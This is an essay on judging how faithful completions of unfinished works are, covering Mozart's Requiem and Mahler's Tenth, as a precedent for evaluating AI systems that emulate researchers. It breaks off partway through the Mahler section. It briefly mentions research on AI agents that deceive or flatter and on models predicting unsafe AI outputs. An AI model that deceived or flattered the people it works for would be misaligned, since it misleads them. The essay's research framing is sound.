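# Completions of unfinished works as precedents for judging fidelity without ground truth

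## What is a completion, and what is there to compare it with?

An emulated researcher is an AI system built to reason and answer as a particular researcher would. Its makers use the person's writing, often all of it, to steer a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Readers can check the system's answers about the researcher's published work against the papers. When the researcher never worked on a question, someone still has to judge whether the answer is faithful to the person, without a paper to check it against.

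Scholars of music and literature have dealt with a version of this problem for about two centuries. When an author dies with a work unfinished, someone else may produce a completion, a version that supplies what the author did not write. Mozart died in December 1791 with his Requiem, a mass for the dead, incomplete. His pupil Franz Xaver Süssmayr, then 25, probably finished it in the first half of 1792, by the estimate in Bärenreiter's preface to its score, and critics were attacking and defending the result in print by the 1820s. They had no finished original to compare it with, and neither did the people who judged the playable versions of Mahler's Tenth Symphony or the novels that editors put together from Hemingway's manuscripts. In all these cases someone worked from a known author's surviving material, and others then argued at length, in writing, about how faithful the result was.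 The same argument arises over an emulated researcher's answer to a new question, but there is no older literature on such answers.

### Why anyone would build an emulated researcher

The simplest method is in *Project MIRI as a Service*, a forum post named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The post proposes collecting everything a person has written, training the best available language model further on it, and repeating this when a better model comes out. According to the post, the result would be an "incomplete but useful" replica.

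*MirrorMind* (2025), a more elaborate design, separates answering *about* a scientist's work from answering *as* the scientist. The system builds a memory, $M_A = \mathrm{Build}(C)$, from the scientist's collected writings $C$, with separate layers for facts, the story of how the scientist's thinking developed, and style. Given a question $q$, it produces an answer $a = \mathrm{Answer}(q, M_A)$, which must be factually right and consistent with the scientist's reasoning style, preferences and "taste".

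*The Relic Condition* (2026) gives a plausible reason why published papers could be enough to imitate a scholar. It argues that peer review punishes loose structure and careers depend on a coherent, citable trail, so a scholar's papers repeat the same definitions, distinctions and refusals. The paper's test is whether people judge the system strikingly similar to the scholar, which falls short of establishing what the scholar would say about something new. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* raises a related concern about calling such systems "digital twins". The term comes from industrial engineering, where it means a computational model that precisely mirrors a physical system. Engineers can check that model by measuring the physical system.

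The demand comes largely from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say the field has more promising directions than people to pursue them. One remedy, which doesn't depend on any particular person, is to build AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments themselves. Wen and colleagues built such agents and report that they outperformed human researchers on one open problem. Anthropic, an AI company, has set agents to work on faults such as deception and flattery, partly because public benchmarks for these already exist.

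When a benchmark can score the result, it matters little who did the work, but much alignment research has no such benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they expect undetected errors there. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful, but concedes that people mostly check conceptual work by thinking about it. Someone who cannot check an answer may at least want to know whose judgement it came from, which makes imitating a trusted researcher look attractive.

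Several arguments support the idea. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) advise having models predict the most useful human outputs, mainly AI safety research, because a model that predicts another AI's output may be predicting an unsafe AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few who did would then accept its extinction, so a system that did both would be a very poor imitation of anyone. In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth gives a simpler version of the argument, that the simulated researchers will do no worse than the real ones would have done.

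All of this holds only as long as the imitation is accurate. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about catastrophe, and a system could satisfy it while badly misrepresenting one scientist's views. johnswentworth himself points out that people want future research for the things nobody has worked out yet, and that a model has to go far outside its training text to produce them.

### Four kinds of gap

Works are left unfinished in different ways, which determines how much evidence a judge has. Dömling's *Zu Deryck Cookes Ausgabe der X. Symphonie Gustav Mahlers* describes four stages in Mahler's autographs, the manuscripts in his own hand. Mahler began with sketches of ideas that he might later change or drop. He then wrote a short score, which sets out the whole piece on a few staves before the instruments are fully assigned. Next he drafted the full score, with a line for each instrument, and finally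 he made a fair copy.

Sometimes a composer settles the harmony but leaves the orchestration unfinished. In much of the Requiem, Mozart wrote out the voices and the bass line and left most of the orchestral parts for later. A judge can test the added parts against Mozart's own harmony, and usually knows which parts were added. Joseph Eybler, who took on the job before Süssmayr, wrote his instrumental parts directly into Mozart's autograph, but *Context and History*, the first chapter of a modern editor's study of the Requiem, notes that he did not try to imitate Mozart's handwriting. Süssmayr had to make a new score. The Internationale Stiftung Mozarteum's *Requiem in D minor*, an entry in the standard catalogue of Mozart's works, accordingly lists Mozart's fragment with Eybler's additions separately from the Requiem in Süssmayr's version. Scholars still disagree, however, about who wrote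 the instrumental parts of the Kyrie.

In a second kind of case, a continuous draft exists but the author never revised it. Mahler drafted his Tenth Symphony from beginning to end in 1910 and died the next year without having reworked it. The music is thin in places, sometimes a single line, but Matthews, who helped the English musicologist Deryck Cooke prepare a playable score, finds no gaps in it in *Gustav Mahler*. According to Dömling, Mahler stopped about halfway between short score and draft full score. Only the first two movements and the opening 30 bars of the third (28 by Matthews's count) had reached draft full score.

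Cooke called his score a performing version, one that presents the draft without claiming to be the finished symphony. Gramophone's *Mahler Symphony No 10* quotes his insistence that it was "in no sense a 'completion'". By "completion" he meant free composition to fill gaps in the structure, as Süssmayr had done. His score is still a completion in the wider sense, where someone else supplies anything the author did not write, because he added counterpoint and orchestrated the last two movements almost from scratch.

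Novels more often have a third kind of gap, in which the author wrote the passages but did not settle their order or selection. Peacock (2022) recounts in *Posthumous publication is a wicked literary problem* that David Foster Wallace left the material for *The Pale King* in a computer file with no plan for its overall structure. Selection can matter as much as order, as in Hemingway's *The Garden of Eden*, whose published text omits two-thirds of the manuscript material. The author wrote nearly all the sentences in such a book, so a reader who looks only at them may not notice the editor's choices about which passages to include and how to order them.

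Sometimes there is nothing by the original author to compare a completion with directly. No autograph by Mozart survives for the Requiem's Sanctus, and Süssmayr claimed the movement as entirely his own. A judge can only compare it with the rest of the Requiem and with Mozart's other music. An emulated researcher's answer to a question the researcher never worked on is a similar case, because it can be compared only with the researcher's work on other questions. If the researcher had left notes towards an answer, the case would be closer to Mahler's.

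### Lost texts and texts never written

"Nothing exists" can mean that the text was lost or that the author never wrote it. An attempt to recover a lost text is a reconstruction, and it is right or wrong whether or not anyone can tell. If the manuscript turns up, it provides ground truth, an independent record of the right answer against which to check any judgement of the reconstruction.

When a work was never finished, the most anyone can discover is another sketch or draft, and authors change those. Bärenreiter, describing a newer completion of Mozart's Requiem, warns that his sketch for an Amen is preliminary in a way that his unfinished score is not. Matthews reports that Mahler altered the structure of the Ninth Symphony's Scherzo when it was already in draft full score, and thinks Mahler would probably have done the same to the second movement of the Tenth. The draft of the Tenth is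 excellent evidence of what Mahler had in mind in 1910, but it does not settle what the finished symphony would have been, and philosophers disagree about whether any fact does.

Scholars do not know which of the two situations applies to the Sanctus, because Süssmayr may have had a sketch by Mozart that is now missing. Richard Maunder, who wanted the movement cut from the Requiem, argued that Mozart was unlikely to have chosen D major for it and that a sketch therefore probably never existed. *Sanctus—Osanna* (2022), a later chapter of the modern editor's study, calls this argument circular and adds that Maunder himself had noticed the same sequence of keys in *The Magic Flute*, written the same year: an aria in G minor, a chorus in D major and a trio in B flat major.

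The chapter's own evidence for a sketch is that Süssmayr made harder choices than he needed to. He set the Osanna, the movement's closing section, as a fugue, in which the voices enter one after another with the same theme, although settings without a fugue outnumber fugues by two to one in Mozart's mature masses. He then brought the theme back after the Benedictus in a different key, which was rare. Someone inventing freely in a hurry would have done something easier, so perhaps he was following instructions.

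The odd choices may point to a sketch by Mozart, but a composer out of his depth would also be expected to make them, and the same chapter finds errors in the fugue that it considers virtually impossible in Mozart. It concludes that any sketch can have held little more than the opening. If there was a sketch, a few bars of the Sanctus are an imperfect copy of what Mozart wrote; otherwise, Süssmayr could be faithful only to Mozart's style.

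For AI systems, researchers can create the first situation on purpose. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the papers of 217 AI researchers, gave language models each person's work on earlier topics, and kept back the papers on the most recent one for comparison. In this held-out test, the later papers serve as a lost text that the judge can compare with the model's imitation. If the researcher never reached a question, the judge has no such text, though a living researcher, unlike Mozart, can still be asked for an opinion.

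### Three meanings of fidelity

Fidelity can mean how closely a completion matches what the author wrote, what the author intended, or what the author would have written. Much of the argument about completions comes from people switching between these meanings.

Fidelity to what the author wrote is the easiest kind to check, because a completion can be compared with the manuscript. Cooke's edition of Mahler's Tenth lets readers make this comparison on the page. According to Dömling, it prints Cooke's additions in small type up to bar 30 of the third movement, and from there on prints a transcription of Mahler's short score beneath Cooke's full score.

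Fidelity to what the author intended needs other evidence, such as letters, plans, instructions and marks in the manuscript. Editors use the term "final intention" for the principle that a text should be what the author last wanted. Cooke's 1964 score used a smaller orchestra than Mahler's for reasons of economy. He and his collaborators later enlarged it because the manuscript showed what size of orchestra Mahler had intended. Fidelity to the written text can also conflict with fidelity to intention. Vladimir Nabokov's *The Original of Laura* appeared as a facsimile of the index cards he wrote it on, which is about as close to the written text as a book can get, but Peacock relates that Nabokov had left instructions to burn the cards.

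Judging whether a completion is faithful to what the author would have written means inferring from the author's habits. Cooke's team kept the tuba silent in the fourth movement of Mahler's Tenth Symphony until the closing section because Mahler had crossed out a tuba part in a similar movement of *Das Lied von der Erde*. Matthews says only that they thought Mahler would have appreciated the effect. Tom Jenks, who edited *The Garden of Eden*, said he tried to make the "same sorts of decisions" Hemingway would have made. Cooke did not claim this kind of fidelity for his score as a whole. He wrote in his preface that Mahler would have refined countless details and occasionally lengthened, cut or moved a phrase, and that the idea that anyone else could do this for him was an illusion.

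Keeping to one meaning is hard in practice. Where the opening section of the Tenth's third movement returns, Mahler wrote only *da capo*, "from the beginning". Cooke repeated the section exactly, though he knew that no other Mahler symphony contains so literal a repeat. This followed Mahler's instruction, but quite possibly not what Mahler would have done with the passage. In a smaller case, from the first movement, Cooke went beyond the written notes. In bar 153 of the draft an oboe joins the second violins and then breaks off. Erwin Ratz, editor of the collected edition, left the oboe out, while Cooke read it as a hint and added more woodwind to build the crescendo that follows. Dömling prefers Ratz's solution as editing and Cooke's as music, and says that this movement has no sharp line between editing the text and composing additions to it.

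For an emulated researcher, fidelity to what the person wrote means agreement with the published papers, and fidelity to intention means agreement with the person's stated aims and plans. Users mostly want a third kind, fidelity to the answer the researcher would have reached, because that answer would draw on the judgement they trust. The available tests tend to measure something closer to agreement with the papers. *MirrorMind* requires an answer to be consistent with the scientist's style and taste *as modelled in* $M_A$, which the system built from the papers. An answer can meet that standard and still differ from what the scientist would have said after a month on the problem. The scientist might also have been wrong, in which case a perfectly faithful answer would be wrong in the same way.

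## How was Mozart's Requiem judged?

For about forty years after Mozart's death, people argued mainly about which parts of the Requiem he had written. The manuscripts settled most of that once they reached the court library in Vienna in the 1830s. Critics and editors have since argued about whether the rest of the score preserves anything Mozart planned, and whether a modern editor may improve it.

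### What Mozart left and who added to it

Count Franz von Walsegg ordered the work anonymously in the summer of 1791, in memory of his wife. Leopold Nowak writes in his preface to the *Requiem* that the count liked to commission pieces from well-known composers and then claim them as his own. He had paid half the fee in advance, so Mozart's widow, Constanze, had to deliver a complete score, and the count had to believe that her husband had written it. Neither had a reason to keep a clear record of who wrote what.

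Constanze seems to have turned first to Joseph Eybler, then 26. In the *Introduction* to the study that includes his *Sanctus—Osanna*, the modern editor Simon Andrews quotes a glowing reference that Mozart gave Eybler in 1790. Eybler took the score on 21 December 1791. In the surviving receipt, he promised to finish by the middle of Lent, according to Ulrich Leisinger's foreword to another edition of the *Requiem*. He wrote instrumental parts into Mozart's autograph as far as the Lacrimosa, where Mozart had stopped after eight bars. Eybler added two bars of soprano melody there and gave up. Süssmayr then took over, perhaps as early as January 1792, since he abandoned a clarinet concerto of his own that bears that date.

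| Part of the mass | What survives in Mozart's hand | Who supplied the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Introit (*Requiem aeternam*) | The whole movement | Nobody |
| Kyrie | The voices and the bass line | An unidentified musician (instruments that double the voices); Süssmayr (trumpets and drums) |
| Sequence, from *Dies irae* to *Confutatis* | The voices, the bass line and occasional instrumental ideas | Eybler, in Mozart's autograph; Süssmayr, in a new score |
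| Lacrimosa, the end of the Sequence | Two bars for violins and violas, then six bars of choir and bass | Eybler (two bars of soprano); Süssmayr (everything else) |
| Offertory (*Domine Jesu*, *Hostias*) | The voices, the bass line and occasional instrumental ideas | Süssmayr |
| Sanctus, with the first Osanna | Nothing | Süssmayr |
| Benedictus, with the second Osanna | Nothing | Süssmayr |
| Agnus Dei | Nothing | Süssmayr |
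| Communion (*Lux aeterna*) | Nothing written for this text | Süssmayr, who set it to Mozart's music for the Introit and Kyrie |

Editors long believed that Mozart had finished the Kyrie as well as the Introit, and Nowak's preface still says so. But in a 1973 article, Nowak pointed out transposition mistakes in the parts for basset horn, a low relative of the clarinet whose written notes differ from the notes it sounds. Some of the handwriting also did not look like Mozart's. Nowak attributed the parts to another pupil, Franz Jacob Freystädtler. Michael Lorenz has since disputed this, and Leisinger agrees with him. The Kyrie manuscript had been in the Vienna library for 135 years before Nowak published his argument.

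### The dispute of 1800 to 1827

Breitkopf & Härtel of Leipzig published the first full score in 1800 without Süssmayr's name. The firm had asked him what his share had been, and he answered on 8 February in a letter that the Mozarteum's edition titles *Franz Xaver Süßmayr an Breitkopf & Härtel in Leipzig*. He wrote that Mozart had completed the four voices and the bass of the Introit, Kyrie, Sequence and Offertory, but had only hinted at the instruments. Süssmayr said he had finished the Sequence from the line *Judicandus homo reus* onwards and had written the Sanctus, Benedictus and Agnus Dei entirely himself. He called his own work unworthy of Mozart. He thought he had been given the task because he had often played and sung the finished pieces with Mozart, who had explained how he meant to orchestrate them.

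Süssmayr's letter has proved fairly accurate. He was wrong about the Introit, which Mozart had fully orchestrated. He was right that Mozart had not finished the Kyrie, though nearly everyone believed Mozart had until Nowak's article. He also claimed that most of the Requiem was his own work, which could be true only if the instrumental parts are counted.

Constanze had different interests, since she had sold the work several times and it was worth more as Mozart's. In *Constanze Mozart to Breitkopf & Härtel, Leipzig* (30 January 1800), she told the publishers that the secret commissioner had come forward, apparently to complain about her. In March 1799 she had told the same firm that Mozart, sensing that he would die, had asked Süssmayr to repeat the fugue at the end. In his own letter, Süssmayr mentions no such request and writes that he took the liberty of repeating the Kyrie fugue to make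 the work more uniform. In *Communio* (2022), Andrews nevertheless treats it as well known that Süssmayr believed he was following an instruction from Mozart that Constanze had passed on.

The public quarrel began in 1825, when Gottfried Weber questioned the authenticity of much of the score in an article in the journal *Cäcilia*. Abbé Maximilian Stadler, a composer who had been close to the events, replied with a defence in 1826 and two sequels in 1827. According to Stadler, Süssmayr had copied Mozart's draft note for note, then followed Mozart's directions for the instruments without adding anything of his own. But Stadler agreed with Süssmayr's letter that Süssmayr had composed the last movements.

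Few people could check any of this, because the manuscripts were in private hands. Stadler had the Sequence as far as the Confutatis, Eybler had the Lacrimosa and the Offertory, and the finished score had gone to Count Walsegg. The court library received Stadler's portion in 1831, Eybler's in 1833 and the finished score in 1838. In the finished score, Süssmayr had imitated Mozart's handwriting and forged his signature, as the editor of a recent revision recounts in Repertoire Explorer's *Einleitung*. Süssmayr dated the score 1792, when Mozart was already dead. According to Leisinger, people believed that the library had bought the original.

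Once all the manuscripts were in one place, scholars could settle what Mozart had written in the surviving pages. Johannes Brahms's edition of 1877 marked the passages M or S, following identifications that Stadler had pencilled into the autograph. Comparing Süssmayr's copy with Mozart's draft also revealed unnoticed changes, such as a tenor note in the Domine Jesu that Süssmayr altered from F to E. The manuscripts therefore ended most of the dispute over fidelity to what Mozart wrote.

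By comparing Süssmayr's instrumental parts with Eybler's, scholars could test Stadler's claim that Süssmayr had only carried out Mozart's directions. Nowak's edition of 1965–66 printed both sets of parts, and they differ. Both men knew Mozart and worked from the same draft within months of his death, so the draft cannot have determined the instrumental parts as closely as Stadler said.

Eybler and Süssmayr agree in a few places, notably at the start of the Tuba mirum. Leisinger suggests that Constanze had a safety copy made before Eybler began, though nobody has found it, and that Süssmayr worked from that copy without seeing Eybler's additions. If so, Mozart's hints were enough in those places to lead both men independently to the same solution. Andrews thinks Süssmayr may have taken over Eybler's work without acknowledgement, in which case the agreement is no evidence about Mozart's intentions.

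### Lost sketches and spoken instructions

No one could tell from the manuscripts whether Süssmayr had worked from sketches that have since disappeared. Constanze spoke of *Zettelchen*, scraps of paper, among Mozart's things. In 1827 she wrote to Stadler that even if Süssmayr had found some fragments for the Sanctus and the rest, the Requiem would still be Mozart's. In his chapter *Agnus Dei*, Andrews urges caution about this letter because Constanze wrote it 36 years after the events and probably meant to answer Weber. Nowak writes in his preface that one sheet of sketches in Mozart's hand for any of these movements would be worth more than all the studies of style, and that without one the scholar stands at an "uncrossable frontier".

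Leisinger points out that if Mozart had given Süssmayr deathbed instructions for finishing the work, Constanze should have gone to Süssmayr first. She later explained that she had been angry with him at the time, for reasons she could no longer remember. In *Lacrymosa*, Andrews adds that Mozart's son recalled a swelling that made the smallest movement impossible for Mozart in his last days, and that Eybler, who helped to nurse him, never mentioned receiving any instructions.

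Andrews still believes part of the story. Constanze wrote that repeating the fugue at the end was "usual in any case", yet hardly anyone in Vienna had composed a requiem with orchestra in the 1780s. But Mozart knew a requiem by Michael Haydn that brings back music from its opening. Andrews infers that Constanze must have learned of the custom from her husband when they talked about his own Requiem, before he fell ill. This is plausible, but she was writing seven years after the work was finished and could have learned of it from other musicians by then.

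Eybler's failure to complete the Lacrimosa is equally hard to interpret. With a sketch or an instruction for the movement, he would probably not have stopped after two bars. Perhaps none existed, or perhaps Süssmayr had the sketches and kept them to himself, which Andrews says he cannot rule out.

### The test by technical error

Because no document settled who had the ideas, critics looked for mistakes. Composers of Mozart's time learned rules for combining voices so that each would sound independent. Two voices an octave apart should not move together to another octave, and the same applies to fifths; these faults are called parallel octaves and fifths. A milder fault, the hidden octave or fifth, occurs when two voices move in the same direction and reach one of these intervals from a different one. A seventh, a dissonant note, should normally resolve by falling a step. If a passage breaks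 such rules in ways that Mozart did not, someone else probably wrote it.

Richard Maunder relied heavily on this test in his 1988 edition. Andrews quotes Maunder's verdict that "straightforward tests of technical competence" had shown the completion of the Lacrimosa, the Sanctus, the Osanna and the Benedictus to be almost certainly spurious. Maunder replaced Süssmayr's ending to the Lacrimosa and moved the Sanctus and Benedictus out of the work and into an appendix. He kept the Agnus Dei, although no manuscript of it in Mozart's hand survives either, because he thought Süssmayr had very probably based it on a sketch by Mozart. His main evidence was its resemblance to earlier music by Mozart, especially a passage from the Gloria of the mass K. 220 (its number in the standard Mozart catalogue).

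Andrews agrees that there was probably a sketch for the Agnus Dei. The K. 220 passage differs in key, tempo and accompaniment, and he thinks Süssmayr, who usually borrowed literally, would not have reworked it so thoroughly. He objects that Maunder did not apply the same reasoning elsewhere. The melody of the Benedictus also resembles a piece by Mozart, from a notebook he made for his pupil Barbara Ployer, but Maunder attributed this to chance. In *Benedictus* (2022), Andrews accepts that Süssmayr may have invented the tune, as he claimed, and still thinks editors should respect its precedents in Mozart.

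Maunder treated mistakes unevenly too. He counted hidden octaves against Süssmayr in the Lacrimosa, but when he met them in the Agnus Dei, he concluded that Mozart must have preferred them as the lesser evil. Yet the Agnus Dei also contains parallel fifths, which are a more serious fault. Maunder also objected that Süssmayr began bar 9 of the Lacrimosa on the same chord that ended bar 8. Andrews finds Mozart doing this in the motet *Ave verum corpus*, and argues that by Maunder's standard Mozart's own bars 4 to 6 of the Lacrimosa would be suspect.

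Maunder and Andrews sometimes disagree about whether a passage contains an error. Maunder hears parallel octaves between tenors and basses in bar 5 of the Sanctus. Andrews replies that the basses reach their D before the tenors do, which changes the harmony. They also identify a chord in bar 10 of the Lacrimosa differently, so Maunder considers it badly spaced while Andrews considers it correct.

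How much weight a mistake deserves depends on how often Mozart made the same one. Neither editor puts it in these terms, but Bayes' rule makes the dependence plain. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that Süssmayr wrote a passage, $M$ the hypothesis that Mozart did, and $E$ the error:

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(M\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(M)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid M)}$$

If Mozart never made the error, $P(E\mid M)$ is zero and a single instance shows that he didn't write the passage. If he made it about as often as Süssmayr did, the last fraction is close to 1 and the error is almost no evidence of who wrote the passage.

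Hardly anyone seems to have measured $P(E\mid M)$. The nearest thing to a measurement is a footnote in *Sanctus—Osanna*, where Andrews counts eight hidden fifths or octaves in Mozart's choral writing for the Introit, each involving at least one inner voice. This shows that an occasional hidden octave cannot identify Süssmayr. But the count covers only one movement, and Andrews gives no comparable count for Süssmayr and does not say how many opportunities for the error each composer had. When he calls the errors in the Osanna "virtually impossible in Mozart", he is relying on his own knowledge of the music, much as Maunder did. Bärenreiter does address $P(E\mid M)$ for the start of the Sanctus, where Süssmayr's voices leap into place with parallel octaves and fifths. It says that no other sacred work by Mozart has such a transition, but the claim comes from a sales brochure that does not list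 the works compared.

Even with good counts, the test could show only who wrote the notes on the page. Mozart's sketches usually contained a melody and perhaps some of the bass, so Süssmayr would have had to write the inner voices even if he had a sketch, and mistakes there are about equally likely with or without one. A mistake in the melody or the bass is more informative. In the Osanna the basses sing a seventh that rises when it should fall, and Andrews concludes that at least this bar of the bass line cannot have come from Mozart. The test can therefore limit what a lost sketch contained, but it cannot show that there was no sketch.

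### The Osanna

Almost every modern editor has changed the Osanna. Süssmayr's first version, in D major, begins with the theme in the basses, followed by the tenors, altos and sopranos. The basses and then the tenors enter again, as if a longer fugue would follow, but the tenors never finish the theme and the movement ends five bars later. Andrews notices that some of the later lines copy earlier ones note for note, and suspects that Süssmayr ended the piece when he ran out of material to copy.

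Other editors agree that the Osanna fugue is too short. Franz Beyer called the development far too brief, Maunder called the continuation ridiculous, and Robert Levin wrote that Süssmayr hurries to the close. Editors can still only infer whether Mozart would have written more. The Sanctus before it lasts only ten bars, which suggests to Andrews that a fugue there ought to be longer.

The Hosanna fugue returns in B flat major after the Benedictus. Among Mozart's mature masses, Andrews finds only one, K. 262, whose second Hosanna is in a different key from the first. Süssmayr could not simply transpose the fugue, because the voices would have been too low, so he redistributed the entries and rewrote some of the lines. Andrews thinks this improved parts of the fugue, but he also finds new mistakes, including parallel fifths between sopranos and altos and a cluster of smaller faults within five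 beats. Another modern specialist, writing in the Bärenreiter brochure, calls the same B flat fugue "technically virtually flawless".

Editors have dealt with the Osanna very differently:

- Beyer, whose edition appeared in 1971, printed two endings. One is Süssmayr's with revised instruments, and the other adds six new bars of cadence. According to Andrews, these were the first newly composed bars that anyone had added to the Requiem since 1792.
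- Maunder cut the Osanna along with the Sanctus and Benedictus.
- Levin kept roughly to Süssmayr's proportions but added a new accompanying melody for the theme and 19 bars of development. He also changed the end of the Benedictus so that the fugue could return in D major.
- Duncan Druce, in 1993, went much further. Andrews admires the craftsmanship of his additions but thinks that they upset the balance of the work. Druce also composed a new Benedictus.
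- Andrews added a passage in the relative minor, with overlapping entries before the close, and like Levin brought the fugue back in D major.
- Michael Ostrzyga, whose completion Bärenreiter published in 2022, thought the B flat fugue the better of the two and used it both times. To make that work he began the Sanctus in D minor. Because this departs so far from the familiar version, he also supplied an alternative with everything in D major.

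Andrews describes his treatment as the least intrusive since Beyer's, though he is judging his own work. In arguing for a lost sketch, he counts the unusual return in B flat among the signs that Süssmayr was following Mozart's wishes, yet his edition changes the key because he is sure that Mozart would not have used it. To reconcile the two, he suggests that Süssmayr may have had a genuine theme without knowing its key, since Mozart often left clefs and key signatures out of rough sketches. If so, the theme is Mozart's and the second key is Süssmayr's mistake. Nothing in the surviving evidence distinguishes this from the simpler possibility that Süssmayr invented both.

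### The Amen sketch

In the early 1960s Wolfgang Plath found a leaf in Berlin with sketches by Mozart, including the opening of a fugue on the word "Amen". The opening is 16 bars long and in D minor, the main key of the Requiem, and its theme resembles the main theme of the Introit. The Lacrimosa ends with the word "Amen", but Mozart's score breaks off long before it. Maunder said there could be "no doubt" that Mozart meant the fugue to end the Sequence, and Christoph Wolff, a leading Mozart scholar, agreed. Maunder and Levin both composed fugues from the sketch. Süssmayr had ended the movement with a plain two-chord Amen, and Andrews finds no evidence that he knew of the sketch.

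Andrews doubts that the sketch belongs there. The theme moves mostly by step, as many fugue themes do, and he thinks it is at least as close to *Misericordias Domini*, an earlier piece by Mozart in the same key. Mozart rewrote the soprano line in two of the bars, left a gap, and ended in an illegible scrawl, so he may not have been satisfied with it. Andrews also asks why Mozart, if he had decided on a fugue, did not complete the Lacrimosa up to the point where the fugue would begin.

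Two further arguments seem weaker. Andrews sees older and more modern styles alternating across the Sequence, which would make the Lacrimosa modern and leave no place for a fugue, but a pattern drawn from so few movements could easily be accidental. He also notes that Michael Haydn's Requiem, which Mozart knew well, ends its Sequence with the same two chords as Süssmayr's version. But he concedes in a footnote that Haydn puts a fairly long choral Amen before them, which could equally support a longer ending in Mozart.

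The same leaf contains a sketch for four bars of the Rex tremendae, the only sketch on the page that certainly belongs to the Requiem. Mozart later wrote out the movement in his score, and those bars differ from the sketch. He often changed his mind in this way, and Andrews concludes that such sketches prove only that Mozart used sketches. So even if Mozart once intended the Amen fugue for the Requiem, he may have dropped it.

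The same caution applies to the lost sketches. Even if Süssmayr faithfully copied the opening of the Agnus Dei from one of them, Mozart might have changed that opening had he lived to finish the movement.

Ostrzyga completed the Amen fugue and let performers decide whether to include it. He borrowed a device for its ending from a D minor fugue by Bach whose theme is almost the same as Mozart's, because Mozart was studying Bach in his last years. Since Süssmayr, composers and, more recently, computer programs have continued the Lacrimosa in many other ways.

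### Keeping the historical version or correcting it

Modern editors have stated quite different aims. Andrews likens Beyer to a restorer of paintings. Beyer wanted to remove Süssmayr's blemishes so that listeners could hear Mozart more clearly, and most of his changes are hard to notice without knowing the score well. Maunder wanted as little of Süssmayr as possible. Andrews says he aims to preserve as much of the traditional version as he can and correct only what conflicts with Mozart's practice. In 2011, the English composer Michael Finnissy imagined Mozart alive today and asked which later composers would have influenced him.

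Ostrzyga aimed, in Bärenreiter's words, for a text as close as possible to "what Mozart could have written in 1791". This is a more modest aim than recovering what Mozart would have written. Many endings might be consistent with Mozart's style and habits, so it makes sense that Ostrzyga offers alternatives. Stylistic evidence could not show that any one of them is the ending Mozart would have chosen.

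According to its title page, Howard Arman's 2024 edition uses his own completion of numbers 1 to 10, from the Introit to the Hostias, and keeps Süssmayr's music for numbers 11 to 14. Arman therefore replaced Süssmayr's contribution where Mozart's own vocal parts and bass survive to guide an editor. He kept Süssmayr's movements where nothing by Mozart survives, which is the part Levin, Druce and Andrews had changed most.

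The editor writing for Repertoire Explorer refuses to add any new music, and objects to the assumption that Mozart's earlier works show what the Requiem should sound like. Mozart's style was changing in his last years, and nobody knows where it was heading. An editor who corrects the Requiem towards Mozart's usual practice may remove something that was new in it. The editor's example is Karl Marguerre, who added flutes, oboes and clarinets to bring the orchestra closer to Mozart's normal one. Mozart's working score has no empty staves or marginal notes to suggest that he wanted them, and neither Eybler nor Süssmayr added any.

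Andrews counters that modern editors have more time than the men who finished the work in 1792, and can examine all of Mozart's music. He says we can only speculate about what Mozart would have written, but it is often much easier to say what he would *not* have written. If an editor is confident that Mozart would never have let a passage stand, leaving it in means performing something under Mozart's name that he would have rejected.

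It is hard to say where such correction should stop. Most editors would fix a wrong accidental. Removing the parallel fifths from the Agnus Dei goes further, because Süssmayr did write them. Adding six bars to the Osanna, or a whole Amen fugue, is new composition. Andrews calls his own policy of editing or replacing where necessary the thin end of a very thick wedge. Eybler's parts raise a similar problem, even though they date from 1791–92. Mozart seems to have thought more highly of Eybler than of Süssmayr, but audiences have known the Requiem with Süssmayr's orchestration for two centuries, and Mozart approved neither man's additions.

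Removing Süssmayr's work altogether is also risky. Only he could have passed on anything from the missing sketches or from conversations with Mozart, and if he did, it survives only in his music. This is why Wolff and Andrews object more strongly to Maunder's cuts than to his criticisms. Andrews therefore judges Süssmayr's movements by their own qualities, without first deciding whether there was a sketch, and corrects them where he thinks they fall short. His corrections could still remove something of Mozart's that nobody recognises as his. Nowak's edition avoids this risk by printing the fragment alone in one volume, and Eybler's additions and the traditional version in another.

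## How did Mahler's Tenth come to be accepted?

Mahler drafted his Tenth Symphony from beginning to end, and most of the draft survives in his own hand. This made it easier to tell which notes were his than it had been with Mozart's Requiem, where critics needed decades to find out what Mozart had written. People argued instead about whether anyone should perform a draft that Mahler would have gone on changing. The conductor Bruno Walter, who had worked closely with Mahler, thought no one should, and Mahler's widow prevented performances of the symphony for more than two years.

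### What Mahler left

Mahler usually drafted a symphony during his summer holidays, as he did the Tenth in 1910, and scored and revised it in the winter. David Matthews, who worked on Cooke's score with his brother Colin, says that Mahler spent the next winter revising the Ninth until he fell ill. Alma Mahler wrote in 1940, in a passage that Dömling quotes, that her husband had also felt a kind of reluctance to touch the Tenth. He therefore left its five movements at different stages of completion.

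| Movement | Length | Draft full score | State of the music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adagio | 275 bars | Whole movement | Playable more or less as it stands |
| 2. Scherzo | 522 bars | Whole movement | Fairly full for about half its length, then very sparse |
| 3. Purgatorio | 170 bars | The first 24, 28 or 30 bars | Short score with many hints of instrumentation; bars 126 to 153 marked only *da capo* |
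| 4. Second scherzo | About 579 bars | None | Short score with a few hints of instrumentation and no tempo marking |
| 5. Finale | 400 bars | None | Short score with a few hints of instrumentation |

Henry (1981), in *A Cooke's Tour of Mahler Tenths*, puts the end of the draft full score at bar 24 of the third movement, earlier than David Matthews or Dömling does. Deryck Cooke favours bar 28 in his preface. Duggan's survey of recordings, *The Mahler Symphonies*, quotes a passage where Cooke refers to Mahler's own orchestration of bars 7 to 28 and relies on the short score from bar 29.

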